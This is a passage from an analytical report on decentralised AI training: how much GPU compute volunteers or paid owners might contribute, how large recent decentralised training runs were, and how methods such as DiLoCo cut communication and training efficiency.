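Ethereum's hash rate also can't be converted into FLOP/s, because mining speed depended mainly on how fast a card could read its memory, and miners chose cards accordingly.

Mining is the most favourable precedent for availability. A card that is switched off earns nothing, so miners who had bought hardware for the purpose ran it almost continuously. Gamers who mined with their own card had to stop whenever they wanted to play.

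### Bitcoin: what payment can build

Bitcoin miners long ago replaced GPUs with chips that can perform only Bitcoin's own calculation, so these chips cannot train a model. Bitcoin is still a useful measure of how much capital a payment scheme can attract.

Epoch AI values the network's infrastructure at about $30 billion. IREN, a Bitcoin-mining company, put the cost of adding 1e18 guesses per second at $30 million in an investor update, including the machines and electrical infrastructure. The whole network was running at about 943 times that rate, which gives $28.3 billion. This is what rebuilding the network would cost at one company's prices in late 2024, so miners may have spent considerably more or less.

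Epoch AI estimates that the same money would pay for an AI data centre of about one gigawatt, or about 600,000 H100e at the previous section's figure of 60,000 per 100 megawatts. But the money went into new, specialised hardware, much of it at industrial sites like IREN's. If an AI network could attract investment on that scale, its contributors would probably buy data-centre chips and put them where electricity is cheap. Bitcoin therefore shows how a network might grow without gaming cards, but provides no evidence about the share of gamers who would take part.

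### Would it pay to rent out a gaming card?

For people who already own a card, the decision to contribute depends largely on whether the payment exceeds the cost of electricity. An RTX 4090 running at its full 450 watts uses 10.8 kilowatt-hours a day. That costs $1.08 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a typical price where electricity is cheap, and $3.24 at 30 cents, which is typical of European countries where it is expensive.

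The income side is less certain. An H100 rented for about $2 an hour in 2025, and rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026, so $2.60 is a fair current figure. If a network paid the same rate per unit of 16-bit speed, the RTX 4090, at 0.17 H100e, would earn 43 cents an hour. Doing the same calculation for two more common cards gives the following daily amounts, assuming that the network uses the card all day:

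| Card | Income at the H100's rate | Electricity at 10 cents | Electricity at 30 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3060 (170 W) | $1.61 | $0.41 | $1.22 |
| RTX 5070 (250 W) | $3.89 | $0.60 | $1.80 |
| RTX 4090 (450 W) | $10.41 | $1.08 | $3.24 |

All three make a profit at both tariffs, but buyers would want a large discount on the full rate to use home machines. For $2.60 an hour, a buyer can rent an H100 with 80 GB of memory and fast links to other GPUs. Matching its nominal speed with RTX 3060s would mean coordinating 39 machines in different homes.

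At half the H100's rate, with electricity at 30 cents, the owner of an RTX 3060 would lose about $0.40 a day, while an RTX 5070 owner would gain $0.15 and an RTX 4090 owner about $2. With electricity at 10 cents, all three would gain, by about $0.40, $1.35 and $4.10 respectively. These figures exclude the power used by the rest of the computer, wear on the card and any network fees. For the RTX 5070 with electricity at 30 cents, powering the rest of the computer would be enough to eliminate the profit.

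Most owners could therefore expect anything from a small loss to a profit of about $40 a month. Some would accept that, since it takes little effort once the software is running. Others wouldn't put up with the noise, the heat or the risk of running a stranger's software for that amount. Owners whose rent includes electricity have a stronger incentive, as do people in cold climates who would otherwise pay for heating.

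Payment would attract owners of fast cards much more than owners of slow ones, so the share of computing power contributed would be larger than the share of cards. If the contributed cards were twice as fast as the average, 1% of owners would provide 2% of the total computing power.

Volunteers face the same costs without the income. Running an RTX 5070 all day costs $18 to $54 a month, which is more than many people would donate to an AI project for long. This is another reason to expect volunteers to limit their hours.

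### Ranges for participation and availability

The table below combines this evidence. The pool is the central estimate of the consumer stock, 12.4 million H100e, multiplied by the two rates.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Volunteers** | | | |
| Participation | 0.0005% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Availability | 20% | 40% | 65% |
| Pool (H100e) | 12 | 500 | 8,000 |
| **Paid owners** | | | |
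| Participation | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| Availability | 40% | 70% | 95% |
| Pool (H100e) | 5,000 | 87,000 | 590,000 |

For volunteers, the low participation rate is GPUGRID's, the central rate is close to Folding@home's just before the pandemic, and the high rate is slightly above Folding@home's peak. A run that takes months would require that level of enthusiasm to last, and in 2020 it did not.

For paid owners, the high rate is close to the middle estimate for Ethereum and assumes that an AI network could pay nearly as well. The low rate assumes that payment would attract no larger a share of owners than Folding@home did at its peak. The central rate lies between them and has no precedent of its own. It implies about 3.3 million GPUs, a fifth of the number that probably mined Ethereum. That seems plausible if the profit per card is small but positive. If buyers would insist on paying less than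 half the H100's rate, an estimate closer to 0.1% would be more reasonable.

The paid availability figures correspond to three kinds of owner. Owners at 40% run their cards only overnight, perhaps on a cheaper electricity tariff. Those at 70% stop for about seven hours a day to use the computer themselves. Those at 95% have dedicated cards, as professional miners did.

The low and high estimates of the pool each combine two extreme assumptions, so the true size is unlikely to be at either end of the range. The difference between volunteers and paid owners is more reliable. In the central case, paying owners makes the pool about 175 times larger, a far greater difference than any plausible error in the count of working cards would make.

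Owners of small and medium clusters should be considered separately because each can add hundreds or thousands of chips. Some joined Folding@home. Accounts with names such as "NVIDIA_Saturn_V", after one of Nvidia's own supercomputers, were increasing their contributions in September 2020. But the project's statistics do not separate data-centre chips from home cards, so they cannot be used to calculate a participation rate for clusters. In a scenario where a fifth of the computing power in these clusters is idle and owners rent out a tenth of that idle power, they would add 20,000 to 50,000 H100e. That is less than the central paid pool of gaming cards, but it would come from far fewer owners, each contributing much more computing power.

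## How much computing power have decentralised training networks gathered so far?

The largest decentralised training run described in a technical report used an average of about 340 H100e of data-centre chips. Gaming cards have contributed far less, about 5 H100e in the run with the best evidence on them. No training network has come close to 87,000 H100e, the previous section's central estimate for a network that pays GPU owners.

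### The main runs

Early projects were tiny. *Distributed Deep Learning in Open Collaborations* (2021) describes a Bengali language model with 17 million parameters, which volunteers trained on tens of cheap or free processors. Since late 2024, start-ups have trained models hundreds to thousands of times larger. The number after each name below is the model's parameter count.

| Run | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Devices | Who supplied them | Completed? |
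|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, 10B | October to November 2024 | 6e22 | Up to 112 H100s | 30 sponsors | Yes |
| INTELLECT-2, 32B | Two weeks in 2025 | Unknown | Over 800 nodes, plus a central cluster | Community members and Prime Intellect | Yes |
| Protocol Model, 8B | By December 2025 | 6e22 to 6e23 | Unknown | Unknown | Yes |
| Pluralis volunteer run, 7.5B | By December 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Volunteers | Unknown |
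| Consilience, 40B | From 2025 | 2.9e23 so far | Unknown | Approved participants | Ongoing in March 2026 |
| Covenant-72B | By March 2026 | 4.8e23 | About 195 B200s, of which 135 contributed | At least 70 participants | Yes |
| Pluralis-8B | May to June 2026 | 3.1e22 | About 61 outside GPUs and 44 of the company's own | The public and Pluralis Research | Yes, at 500 billion tokens |

The figures for INTELLECT-1, Consilience and Covenant-72B are 6 × parameters × tokens. The figure for Pluralis-8B is the developer's own measurement. Epoch AI gives the range for the Protocol Model, an earlier project by the start-up Pluralis Research, and mentions the 7.5B run.

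Companies and individuals lent servers with eight H100s each to train INTELLECT-1. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that grew from four servers to 14, in up to eight data centres on three continents.

INTELLECT-2 started from an existing model, QwQ-32B, and improved it with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training reinforces the successful attempts (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025). Contributors' machines generated the attempts, while Prime Intellect's cluster made all the changes to the model. The contributors did about 4.5 times as much computing as the cluster, or roughly 80% of the total. Generating attempts is much easier to spread over the internet than training a model from scratch, so the 800 nodes are not comparable with the device counts for the other runs.

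*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest run in the table. The team expected each participant to bring at least eight B200s, Nvidia data-centre chips that each count as about 2.5 H100e. Participants earned rewards through Bittensor, a blockchain network. On average, 24.4 participants were active and the run used work from 16.9 of them. At eight chips each, those 16.9 had about 340 H100e, though some brought more. The team had to extend its training schedule because fewer participants joined than planned.

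Pluralis-8B trained on 500 billion tokens in 40 days. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) lists settings for a schedule of 154,900 steps, enough to go through the 1.3-trillion-token dataset once, but the run ended after 60,000 steps.

### Did any run use home computers?

INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B used only data-centre chips. These projects show that some owners of expensive servers will lend them or run them for rewards, but they provide no evidence about gamers. INTELLECT-2 allowed consumer GPUs, but contributors also supplied whole servers of H100s, so its 800 nodes can't be counted as 800 home computers.

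Pluralis-8B is the most useful case because its organisers excluded all data-centre chips except the L40S, a lower-grade card. Contributors needed a GPU with at least 24 GB of memory, as well as 80 GB of main memory, a download speed of 200 Mbit/s and a network delay of no more than 80 milliseconds.

Avraham and colleagues call the contributors' hardware "predominantly consumer GPUs", but they count professional workstation cards as consumer GPUs. Machines with RTX 4090s or 5090s, the only gaming cards, made up 55% of the 330 that contributed at some point. They made up about 49% of the machines online in late May and about 40% by late June. These lower shares suggest that gaming cards stayed for shorter periods than the others.

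With 61 contributors' machines online in late May, the share of gaming cards at that time works out to about 30 cards. Their combined peak 16-bit speed was about 5.4e15 FLOP/s, or 5.5 H100e. By late June, the total had fallen to about 24 cards, or 4.9 H100e.

The network had about 40 H100e, and Pluralis probably supplied more than half of that. The model was split into seven parts, and only Pluralis's machines worked on the first and last. Those machines averaged 504 TFLOP/s each. If the company's other 20 machines were equally fast, Pluralis supplied 56% of the total and everyone else supplied about 18 H100e.

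Many of the contributed cards may not have been in homes. The median contributor's machine had 504 GB of main memory, far more than a gaming PC normally has, and a download speed of 703 Mbit/s. Around step 40,000, a large group of machines left at the same time. Avraham and colleagues suggest that an operator may have withdrawn them or that a computing provider may have had a failure. Either would mean that someone was running many machines together.

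This network was small partly because Pluralis admitted at most about 60 contributors at a time, and the places filled within two days. Counted by internet address, 612 clients tried to join, and 404 never got in.

A higher limit would therefore have produced a larger network, but not an enormous one. The 208 clients admitted brought an average of 1.6 machines each. If all 612 had done the same, with machines as fast as the average contributor's, and stayed online throughout, they would have supplied about 290 H100e. More people might have applied if they had expected to get in, but there is no way to tell how many.

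### How fast the networks ran

Dividing a run's training compute by its length gives its average speed. INTELLECT-1 averaged 1.7e16 FLOP/s over 42 days, and Pluralis-8B averaged 8.9e15 FLOP/s over 40 days.

Epoch AI gives a much higher figure for Templar, the network that trained Covenant-72B. In December 2025, while the run was in progress, it put Templar's "effective throughput" at 9e17 FLOP/s. The settings that Lidin and colleagues later published make it possible to check this:

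| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per participant in one round | 30 steps × 192 passages × 2,048 tokens | 11.8 million |
| Length of a round | 20 minutes of computing + 70 seconds of exchanging data | 1,270 seconds |
| Tokens per second for the network | 11.8 million × 16.9 participants ÷ 1,270 | 157,000 |
| Speed | 157,000 × 6 × 72 billion parameters | 6.8e16 FLOP/s |

A rate of 6.8e16 FLOP/s is about a thirteenth of Epoch AI's figure of 9e17. At the lower rate, training on 1.1 trillion tokens takes 81 days. At the higher rate it would have taken six days, which is hard to believe for a network that worked in 20-minute rounds with about 17 participants.

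Epoch AI may have used the chips' peak speed. The roughly 195 B200s active on average would have a combined 8-bit peak of about 9.7e17 FLOP/s, close to the figure Epoch AI published. The network might also have been larger in December 2025 than its average over the run, but this could explain only a small part of the gap because the run used at most 20 participants' work in each round.

The lower figure also fits better with the rest of Epoch AI's article. The low end of the article's growth range, 30-fold, is apparently based on Folding@home's 2.43e18 FLOP/s, which implies a starting speed of about 8e16 FLOP/s. If Templar ran at 6.8e16 FLOP/s, it was about 4,400 times slower than the frontier data centre that Epoch AI compares it with, rather than 300 times.

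### What a device count includes

A network can describe its size in at least four ways:

- **Registered** devices have signed up at some point.
- **Online** devices are currently in contact with the network.
- **Rented** devices have a paying customer, who may be using them for any kind of work or leaving them idle.
- **Training** devices are doing work that goes into the model.

Only the last of these measures the computing power that a training run has. The records from Pluralis-8B show how far apart the counts can be:

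| What is counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Requests to join | 3,334,054 |
| Clients that asked to join | 612 |
| Machines that contributed at some point | 330 |
| Clients admitted at least once | 208 |
| Contributors' machines online at one time | About 61 |

Most of the requests came from software that kept retrying while the network was full. A careless or dishonest operator could still present the accurate count of 3.3 million requests as a sign of the network's size.

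Turnover inflates cumulative counts, as it did Folding@home's 50-day totals. Contributors' machines joined 669 times, including returns. Spread over about 61 places and five weeks, that makes the average stay roughly three days. In the 2021 Bengali project, the median volunteer likewise contributed only about 1.5 days of GPU time.

Some online machines are not yet contributing. In Pluralis-8B, a new machine spent 500 training steps catching up with the others, which took about seven hours at the network's usual speed. The organisers removed any machine that failed to complete two out of three consecutive exchanges of data.

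False records are another problem. In INTELLECT-2, the contributor's own computer detects its GPU and memory, sends a description to the network, and then regularly sends a short signal, called a heartbeat, to show that it is still running. A heartbeat proves that some computer is running the software, but not that the GPU in the description exists. If a network paid people to register devices, they would have a reason to register fake ones.

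Prime Intellect dealt with this by checking contributors' work. With each answer, a contributor's machine sent a compact record of the model's internal calculations. A trusted computer repeated a sample of these calculations, up to 100 times faster than the machine had generated the answer, and compared the results. Prime Intellect removed and penalised machines that failed the check. A count of the machines that passed would be better evidence of the network's size than the 800 nodes that Epoch AI reports.

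Even an accurate count of nodes does not show how many people own them. The INTELLECT-2 report thanks 18 contributors by name or username. The list may be incomplete, but it suggests that some contributors supplied many nodes each.

### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can't inspect the machines, but they can check whether the claimed hardware is consistent with the work it supposedly did. The simplest check is the 6 × parameters × tokens formula. Two of the six operations go into making a prediction, and the other four into working out how to correct the parameters. For INTELLECT-1, the formula gives:

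6 × 10 billion parameters × 1 trillion tokens = 6e22 FLOP

The headline hardware figures suggest considerably more. If 112 H100s had run for 42 days at the report's 36 to 41% utilisation, they would have performed 1.4e23 to 1.7e23 FLOP. The network must therefore have been smaller for much of that time, or idle for part of it.

Details in the report show that both happened:

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
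|---|---|---|
| Total training steps | Step 74,700 was about 80% of the way | About 93,000 |
| Tokens per server in each step | 128 passages × 8,192 tokens | 1.05 million |
| Average number of servers | 1 trillion ÷ 93,000 ÷ 1.05 million | About 10, or 80 H100s |
| Time spent computing | 93,000 steps at 38 minutes per 100 | About 25 days |

The report does not say that the 128 passages are per server, but if they were the total for the whole network, the run would have processed only a tenth of the claimed tokens.

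INTELLECT-1 therefore used about 80 H100s for 25 days, less than half the GPU time that "112 H100s for 42 days" implies. Exchanging data probably took between one and seven of the remaining 17 days. Some of the rest was lost to pauses of 30 to 60 minutes whenever a new server joined, and to restarting from an earlier saved version of the model after four of 12 servers dropped out at once.

The two methods also give similar totals. To perform 6e22 FLOP in 25 days, 80 H100s would have to run at about 35% of their peak speed. The formula leaves out the work of comparing tokens with each other, which adds roughly a quarter to the computation for passages of this length. Including it raises the figure to about 44%, close to the 43% that Jaghouar and colleagues measured for INTELLECT-1 without communication.

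This check can expose an exaggerated device count, but it depends on the developer reporting the token count honestly. For Pluralis-8B, it gives 2.6e22 FLOP, about a sixth less than the developer's measurement, a reasonable match given what the formula leaves out.

If the developer publishes the finished model, testing it provides a separate check on how much training it received, because models with similar amounts of training should perform about equally well. Epoch AI estimates that INTELLECT-1 is about as capable as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a centrally trained model from around the same time with similar training compute.

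Lidin and colleagues tested several published models under the same conditions. One test was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, where random guessing scores 25%. The table adds each model's training compute, calculated as 6 × parameters × tokens.

| Model | Training | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Decentralised | 6e22 | 32.7% |
| Consilience 40B | Decentralised | 2.9e23 | 24.2% |
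| Covenant-72B | Decentralised | 4.8e23 | 67.1% |
| LLM360 K2 | Centralised | 5.5e23 | 65.5% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | Centralised | 8.4e23 | 65.6% |

Covenant-72B's score is about what one would expect from its claimed compute. This is only rough evidence for the claim, because the models used different training data, and the last stage of Covenant-72B's training included question-and-answer material that may have helped it on tests like this one.

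Consilience did no better than guessing on one test and scored lower than INTELLECT-1 on the six others, although it had almost five times as much training compute. The model was still in training, and its data or training method may have been worse, so its low scores neither support the claimed computing power nor show that anyone overstated it.

Payment records are most useful when a network pays only for work it has checked. In Covenant-72B, a program tested whether a sample of the contributions improved the model's predictions. It penalised participants whose work helped more on other data than on their assigned data, since that could mean they had copied someone else. A reward on the blockchain is therefore reasonable evidence that a participant did some training.

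It is weaker evidence of how many participants there were. Lidin and colleagues counted 70 account numbers and treat this as a minimum, because an account can pass from one owner to another. But one owner can also hold several accounts, so the number of owners could be below 70.

Test results can also contradict a developer's claims. Jaghouar and colleagues reported that INTELLECT-2 was slightly better at maths and coding than QwQ-32B, the model it started from. Kryś and colleagues cite later tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse, though it is unclear whether decentralised training was the cause.

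## How much of a pool's computing power would become useful training?

A network of about 100 data-centre nodes would probably turn about 14% of its peak computing power into effective compute, and a network of 10,000 home graphics cards about 3%. Both estimates are uncertain, and nobody has measured the second directly. The methods that networks use to cope with slow internet connections cause more of the loss than the slow connections themselves.

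### The bandwidth problem

When several machines train one model in the ordinary way, each holds a copy of the model and works on different data. After every step, they exchange gradients (the corrections calculated from the latest data, one number per parameter) and average them, which keeps the copies identical. Machines in a data centre can make this exchange quickly, but home internet connections are far too slow for it.

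Epoch AI shows this with an upload speed of 60 Mbps and 32 bits per number, assuming that downloads take as long as uploads. If each exchange may take ten minutes, the largest possible model is:

60 million bits per second × 600 seconds ÷ 2 directions ÷ 32 bits ≈ 600 million parameters

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, would take far too long:

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
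|---|---|---|
| Number of updates | 14.8 trillion tokens ÷ 63 million per update | 235,000 |
| Time per exchange | 2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second | About 8 days |
| Total | 235,000 × 8 days | About 5,000 years |

A speed of 60 Mbps is realistic for the US. In early 2026, the speed-testing company Ookla measured median speeds on US fixed lines of 68.31 Mbps for uploads and 316.34 Mbps for downloads, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla*. At these speeds, ten minutes would be enough for a model with about 1 billion parameters, and DeepSeek-V3 would take about 2,800 years.

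Many other countries have slower connections. SpeedOf.Me's *State of Internet Speed H1 2026* puts desktop upload speeds at 39 Mbps. ISPreview reports a global average of 19.9 Mbps from the same company's tests in 119 countries. At 19.9 Mbps, the ten-minute limit falls to about 190 million parameters.

### Exchanging data less often

Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo in 2023 to reduce the number of exchanges. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, describe how it works:

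1. Every node starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each node trains its copy on its own data for a fixed number of steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each node calculates how far its parameters have moved and sends the difference.
4. The network averages these differences and uses the result to update the shared model. It also carries over part of the previous updates, which works better than plain averaging.
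5. Every node downloads the updated model and starts again.

With DiLoCo, each exchange is as large as before, but there are far fewer of them. According to Epoch AI, it could go up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would need 470 exchanges instead of 235,000, and the transfers would take about 10 years.

Compression reduces the size of each exchange. Streaming DiLoCo, a 2025 version of the method, sends 4 bits per number instead of 32. SparseLoCo, the method behind Covenant-72B, also sends only the most important values. Each node saves the values it leaves out and adds them to later updates, so the information isn't lost. If nodes sent a quarter of the values at 4 bits each, the 10 years would shrink to about four months.

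That figure is optimistic because nodes also have to send the positions of the values they keep. Downloads would also shrink less than uploads, because an average of many nodes' updates has fewer gaps than any single update. Epoch AI warns that developers have not yet tested many of these techniques together or at large scale.

Streaming DiLoCo also lets nodes train while they exchange data. Each node exchanges one fragment of the model at a time and merges the updated version a few training steps later. INTELLECT-1's nodes, by contrast, trained for about 38 minutes and then stopped for 7 to exchange data, so they were training 84% of the time.

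Sending data during computing could have kept all 7 minutes of communication from adding to the training time. Epoch AI calculates that INTELLECT-1 could then have trained a model about 2.7 times larger over the same connections. The gain is smaller than the ratio of computing to communication time, 38 to 7, because a larger model has more data to send and would normally train on a larger network, which finishes its computing sooner.

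### What a home connection could handle

A slow chip needs less bandwidth than a fast one because it takes longer to produce each update. Suppose an RTX 4090 trains a model with 1 billion parameters on a 60 Mbps connection, processing 50,000 tokens per step. At 30% of its peak 16-bit speed, it takes about 6 seconds to compute each step.

| Steps between exchanges | Bits per number | Computing | Exchanging | Share of time computing |
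|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 6 seconds | 18 minutes | 0.6% |
| 100 | 32 | 10 minutes | 18 minutes | 36% |
| 500 | 32 | 50 minutes | 18 minutes | 74% |
| 500 | 4 | 50 minutes | 2 minutes | 96% |

A home connection is therefore fast enough for a model that fits on one card, if the card has plenty of work to do between exchanges. Data-centre nodes need much more bandwidth. In Charles and colleagues' simulation, a 10-billion-parameter model that takes 0.8 seconds per step needs 1.4 Gbit/s to keep chips busy half the time, even with 100 steps between exchanges. Ordinary training would need 104.8 Gbit/s.

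Experiments show a similar pattern. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports that DiLoCo used 36 to 53% of the available computing time with 100 steps between exchanges, and 74 to 85% with 500. A variant that spends less time waiting for exchanges reached 92 to 96% with 500 steps.

Studies disagree somewhat about how long the gaps can be. Charles and colleagues tested gaps of up to 300 steps and found that larger models tolerated long gaps better. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* found the opposite at 1,000 steps, where models with 600 million and 1.5 billion parameters degraded noticeably more than one with 160 million. The smallest model was also trained on different data, so size may not be the only reason. Both results could be right if larger models tolerate moderate gaps but not very long ones.

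### Splitting a model between cards

With DiLoCo, every node must hold the whole model. The memory limits described earlier would restrict an RTX 4090 to about 1.5 billion parameters, so a network of these cards could not train DeepSeek-V3 this way, however fast its connections.

A small model would also waste much of a large network's computing power. The usual rule of thumb is 20 tokens of training data per parameter. Training a model with 1.5 billion parameters on that much data takes about 2.7e20 FLOP. If the network delivered 1e23 FLOP, it would train the model on about 370 times as much data as the rule recommends. Extra data keeps improving a small model, but by less and less. Charles and colleagues tested DiLoCo with up to 16 times the recommended amount of data.

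The alternative is to give each card only some of the model's layers. In SWARM, a method from 2023, a card processes its layers and passes the results to a card that holds the next ones. Corrections travel back the same way. Several cards hold copies of each layer, so if one drops out, its work can go to another.

In *Decentralized Training Looms*, an article for Pluralis Research, Long (2024) points out that one layer of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 takes only about 2 GB at 16 bits. Training needs eight times as much memory per parameter, or about 16 GB, so a 24 GB card has room for one layer. The model has 80 layers, so about 80 cards could hold one copy of it.

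Splitting a model across cards works better for larger models. Doubling a model's width doubles the data that cards pass on but quadruples the computing, so cards spend a smaller share of their time waiting. Protocol Models, from Pluralis, compress the data passed between layers by up to 100 times.

Cards have to exchange data during every step, so network delay is a problem as well as bandwidth. Long reports that SWARM-type training of a model with 1.3 billion parameters ran at about half speed over 200 Mbps connections, which are about three times as fast as the median US upload speed and ten times the global average. He argues that more compression would make the overhead negligible, though his company has a commercial interest in the method.

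In a more recent test, the Pluralis-8B run averaged 8.9e15 FLOP/s on machines with a combined peak of about 40 H100e, a utilisation of about 22%. Pluralis supplied more than half of that hardware and turned away contributors with slow connections, so 22% is probably near the top of the range for home cards.

Long also argues that low utilisation matters less on home computers, because their owners bought them for other purposes. The unused capacity therefore costs less, but a network at 10% utilisation still delivers half as much training as it would at 20%.

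### What more nodes cost in quality

DiLoCo makes less progress from the same amount of computing as the number of nodes grows. Researchers measure this with the model's loss, which is lower when the model predicts unseen text better. An increase in loss can be converted into an equivalent cut in computing power. In Charles and colleagues' results for ordinary training, a 1% higher loss corresponds to dividing training compute by about 1.23.

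These results are the source of Epoch AI's 1.5-fold cut in training compute for eight nodes. Its sixfold cut for 10,000 nodes is consistent with assuming that every further eightfold increase costs another factor of 1.5. Ten thousand is 8 multiplied by itself about 4.43 times, so:

1.5^4.43 ≈ 6

This extends the trend to 1,250 times the largest number of nodes that Charles and colleagues tested. Their own formula, fitted to all the model sizes together, gives an almost ninefold cut at 10,000 nodes.

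Later experiments used more nodes but smaller models. In *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026) tested up to 128 nodes. They also tried an improved version of DiLoCo called IsoLoCo, which stops a few dominant patterns in the averaged update from outweighing the rest. In *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling*, Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues (2026) tested up to 96 nodes with different optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into changes to the parameters.

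The table compares some of their results with Epoch AI's trend. The loss figures are measured, and the equivalent cuts come from the conversion above.

| Experiment | Model size | Nodes | Increase in loss | Equivalent cut in compute | Epoch AI's trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo (Charles and colleagues) | 2.4 billion | 8 | 1.1% | 1.25-fold | 1.5-fold |
| DiLoCo (Horoi and colleagues) | 512 million | 64 | 8.7% | 6-fold | 2.3-fold |
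| IsoLoCo (Horoi and colleagues) | 512 million | 64 | 3.2% | 1.9-fold | 2.3-fold |
| DiLoCo with AdamW, the usual optimiser (Belilovsky and colleagues) | 512 million | 96 | 12% | 10-fold | 2.4-fold |
| DiLoCo with SPlus, a newer optimiser (Belilovsky and colleagues) | 512 million | 96 | 2.1% | 1.5-fold | 2.4-fold |

Epoch AI's trend is therefore too optimistic for the original method on small models, but reasonable for the best new methods up to about 100 nodes. The SPlus result looks slightly better than it should because Belilovsky and colleagues compare each optimiser with ordinary training using the same optimiser. A company with a single data centre could choose whichever optimiser works best there, and against that baseline SPlus at 96 nodes loses 3.9%, equivalent to a 2.2-fold cut.

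It is hard to say what would happen at 10,000 nodes, partly because each eightfold increase in nodes seems to raise the loss by more than the last. In Horoi and colleagues' smallest model, going from 1 to 8 nodes raised DiLoCo's loss by 2.8%, and going from 8 to 64 raised it by another 8.3%. IsoLoCo's loss followed the same pattern. An extrapolation that assumed a constant factor for each eightfold increase would miss this acceleration.

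However, the cut is smaller for larger models. In Charles and colleagues' experiments with 8 nodes, the equivalent cut in computing power fell from 1.9-fold with 90 million parameters to 1.25-fold with 2.4 billion. If each eightfold increase in nodes caused only a 1.25-fold cut, the total cut at 10,000 nodes would be 2.7-fold. But the improvement with model size may not continue. With 4 nodes, a model with 10 billion parameters did no better relative to ordinary training than the one with 2.4 billion, although the researchers tuned it less thoroughly.

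Exchanging data a little more often would not solve the problem. AdamW adjusts each gradient according to the recent size of its values, and the result differs if nodes adjust their gradients before averaging them rather than after. Belilovsky and colleagues tested this with 64 nodes and a model of 178 million parameters. With 30 steps between exchanges, the loss was 11% higher than in ordinary training. It was still almost 10% higher when nodes averaged their updates after every step, though that test used a simpler averaging rule.

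Small batches make this worse. A batch is the data the whole network processes in one step, and making it too large wastes computing. Horoi and colleagues kept the batch at 524,000 tokens for their smallest model, so with 128 nodes, each processed only two passages of text per step. DiLoCo tolerates larger batches as nodes are added, but under Charles and colleagues' formula, the best batch size only doubles when the number of nodes grows eightfold.

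This also limits the RTX 4090 example. Horoi and colleagues used batches of 2 million tokens for models with 1 billion parameters, which is enough for 40 cards at 50,000 tokens each. If 1,000 cards shared that batch, each would finish a step in about a quarter of a second. Even with 500 steps between exchanges and 4-bit compression, the cards would compute less than half the time.

A large network of home cards would therefore have to combine the two approaches, with each group of cards holding one copy of a large model. At 80 cards per copy, 10,000 cards would hold 125 copies. The loss of quality would then be closer to what was measured for about 100 nodes than to what was extrapolated for 10,000. But the cards in each group would have to exchange data constantly, which lowers utilisation.

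### Slow, mixed and disappearing machines

Machines in the Pluralis-8B run stayed for only about three days on average, so they spent roughly a tenth of their time online catching up before they contributed anything. Covenant-72B used the work of only about 70% of its active participants.

Google DeepMind's Decoupled DiLoCo is the most thorough attempt to deal with such interruptions. It divides the chips into groups called learners, each with its own copy of the model (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, April 2026). The learners send fragments of their copies to a central program, the syncer, which runs on ordinary processors.

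The syncer waits for a minimum number of learners, which can be as low as one, and then briefly for others if this won't delay training. It gives more weight to learners that have processed more data. If a learner fails, the others continue, and the failed learner can later copy the current state from one of them.

The team trained a model with 5 billion parameters while simulating the failures that 1.2 million chips would have if each failed once a year. With eight learners, the system spent 88% of its time on useful work. Ordinary training reached 58% when it could continue without the failed chips, and 27% when it had to stop. The company's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), compares the 88% only with the 27%, which makes the improvement look larger. The model scored almost the same as with ordinary training, averaging 69.8% against 69.7% on text tests and 58.6% against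 59.4% on image tests.

The simulated failure rate is relevant to home computers. If 1.2 million chips each fail once a year, one fails about every 26 seconds. In a pool of 10,000 home cards that each stayed for three days, one would also leave about every 26 seconds. But a home card would probably take longer to replace, and the experiment had only eight learners, all in data centres.

Google also trained a model with 12 billion parameters across four US regions, over connections of 2 to 5 Gbps, at least 29 times the median US home upload speed. Google used only its own TPUs, so the method did not have to deal with dishonest contributors.

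The same paper tested mixed hardware by combining two generations of TPU, where the slowest learners were 18% behind the fastest, and adding a further 10% of random variation. When the syncer waited for all eight learners, they did useful work 84% of the time. When it waited for only one, this rose to 100%, but the average score on image tests fell from 37.6% to 25.7%. Adding the short extra wait brought the score back to 37.0% without any idle time.

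Gaming cards vary far more than that. An RTX 4090 is about 6.5 times as fast as an RTX 3060 in 16-bit arithmetic, so if both had to finish the same amount of work before each exchange, the faster card would be busy only 15% of the time. Letting each card do as much work as it can between exchanges would avoid this idle time, but nobody has shown that this preserves model quality when speeds differ so much.

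Machines available only part of the time are less of a problem. In another of the team's experiments, the number of learners rose from 4 to 16 for parts of the run, to imitate computers that are free at night. Training took 62% as long as with 4 learners throughout, which is about the best possible for that much extra hardware, and the model was just as good.

### Why reinforcement learning suits weaker devices

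Reinforcement learning avoids many of these problems because most nodes only have to generate answers, as contributors' machines did in INTELLECT-2.

- **Memory:** A card can generate answers with a model about eight times as large as the largest one it can train.
- **Uploads:** A node sends back text instead of gradients. An answer of 10,000 tokens is about 40 kilobytes, which takes less than a hundredth of a second to upload at the median US speed.
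- **Timing:** Epoch AI notes that nodes can often use a version of the model that is 2 to 5 updates old, so they can continue working while they download a new one.
- **Disappearing nodes:** If a machine leaves, the network loses only its unfinished answers.
- **Number of nodes:** Nobody has to average thousands of slightly different models, so adding nodes doesn't cause the loss of quality seen with DiLoCo.

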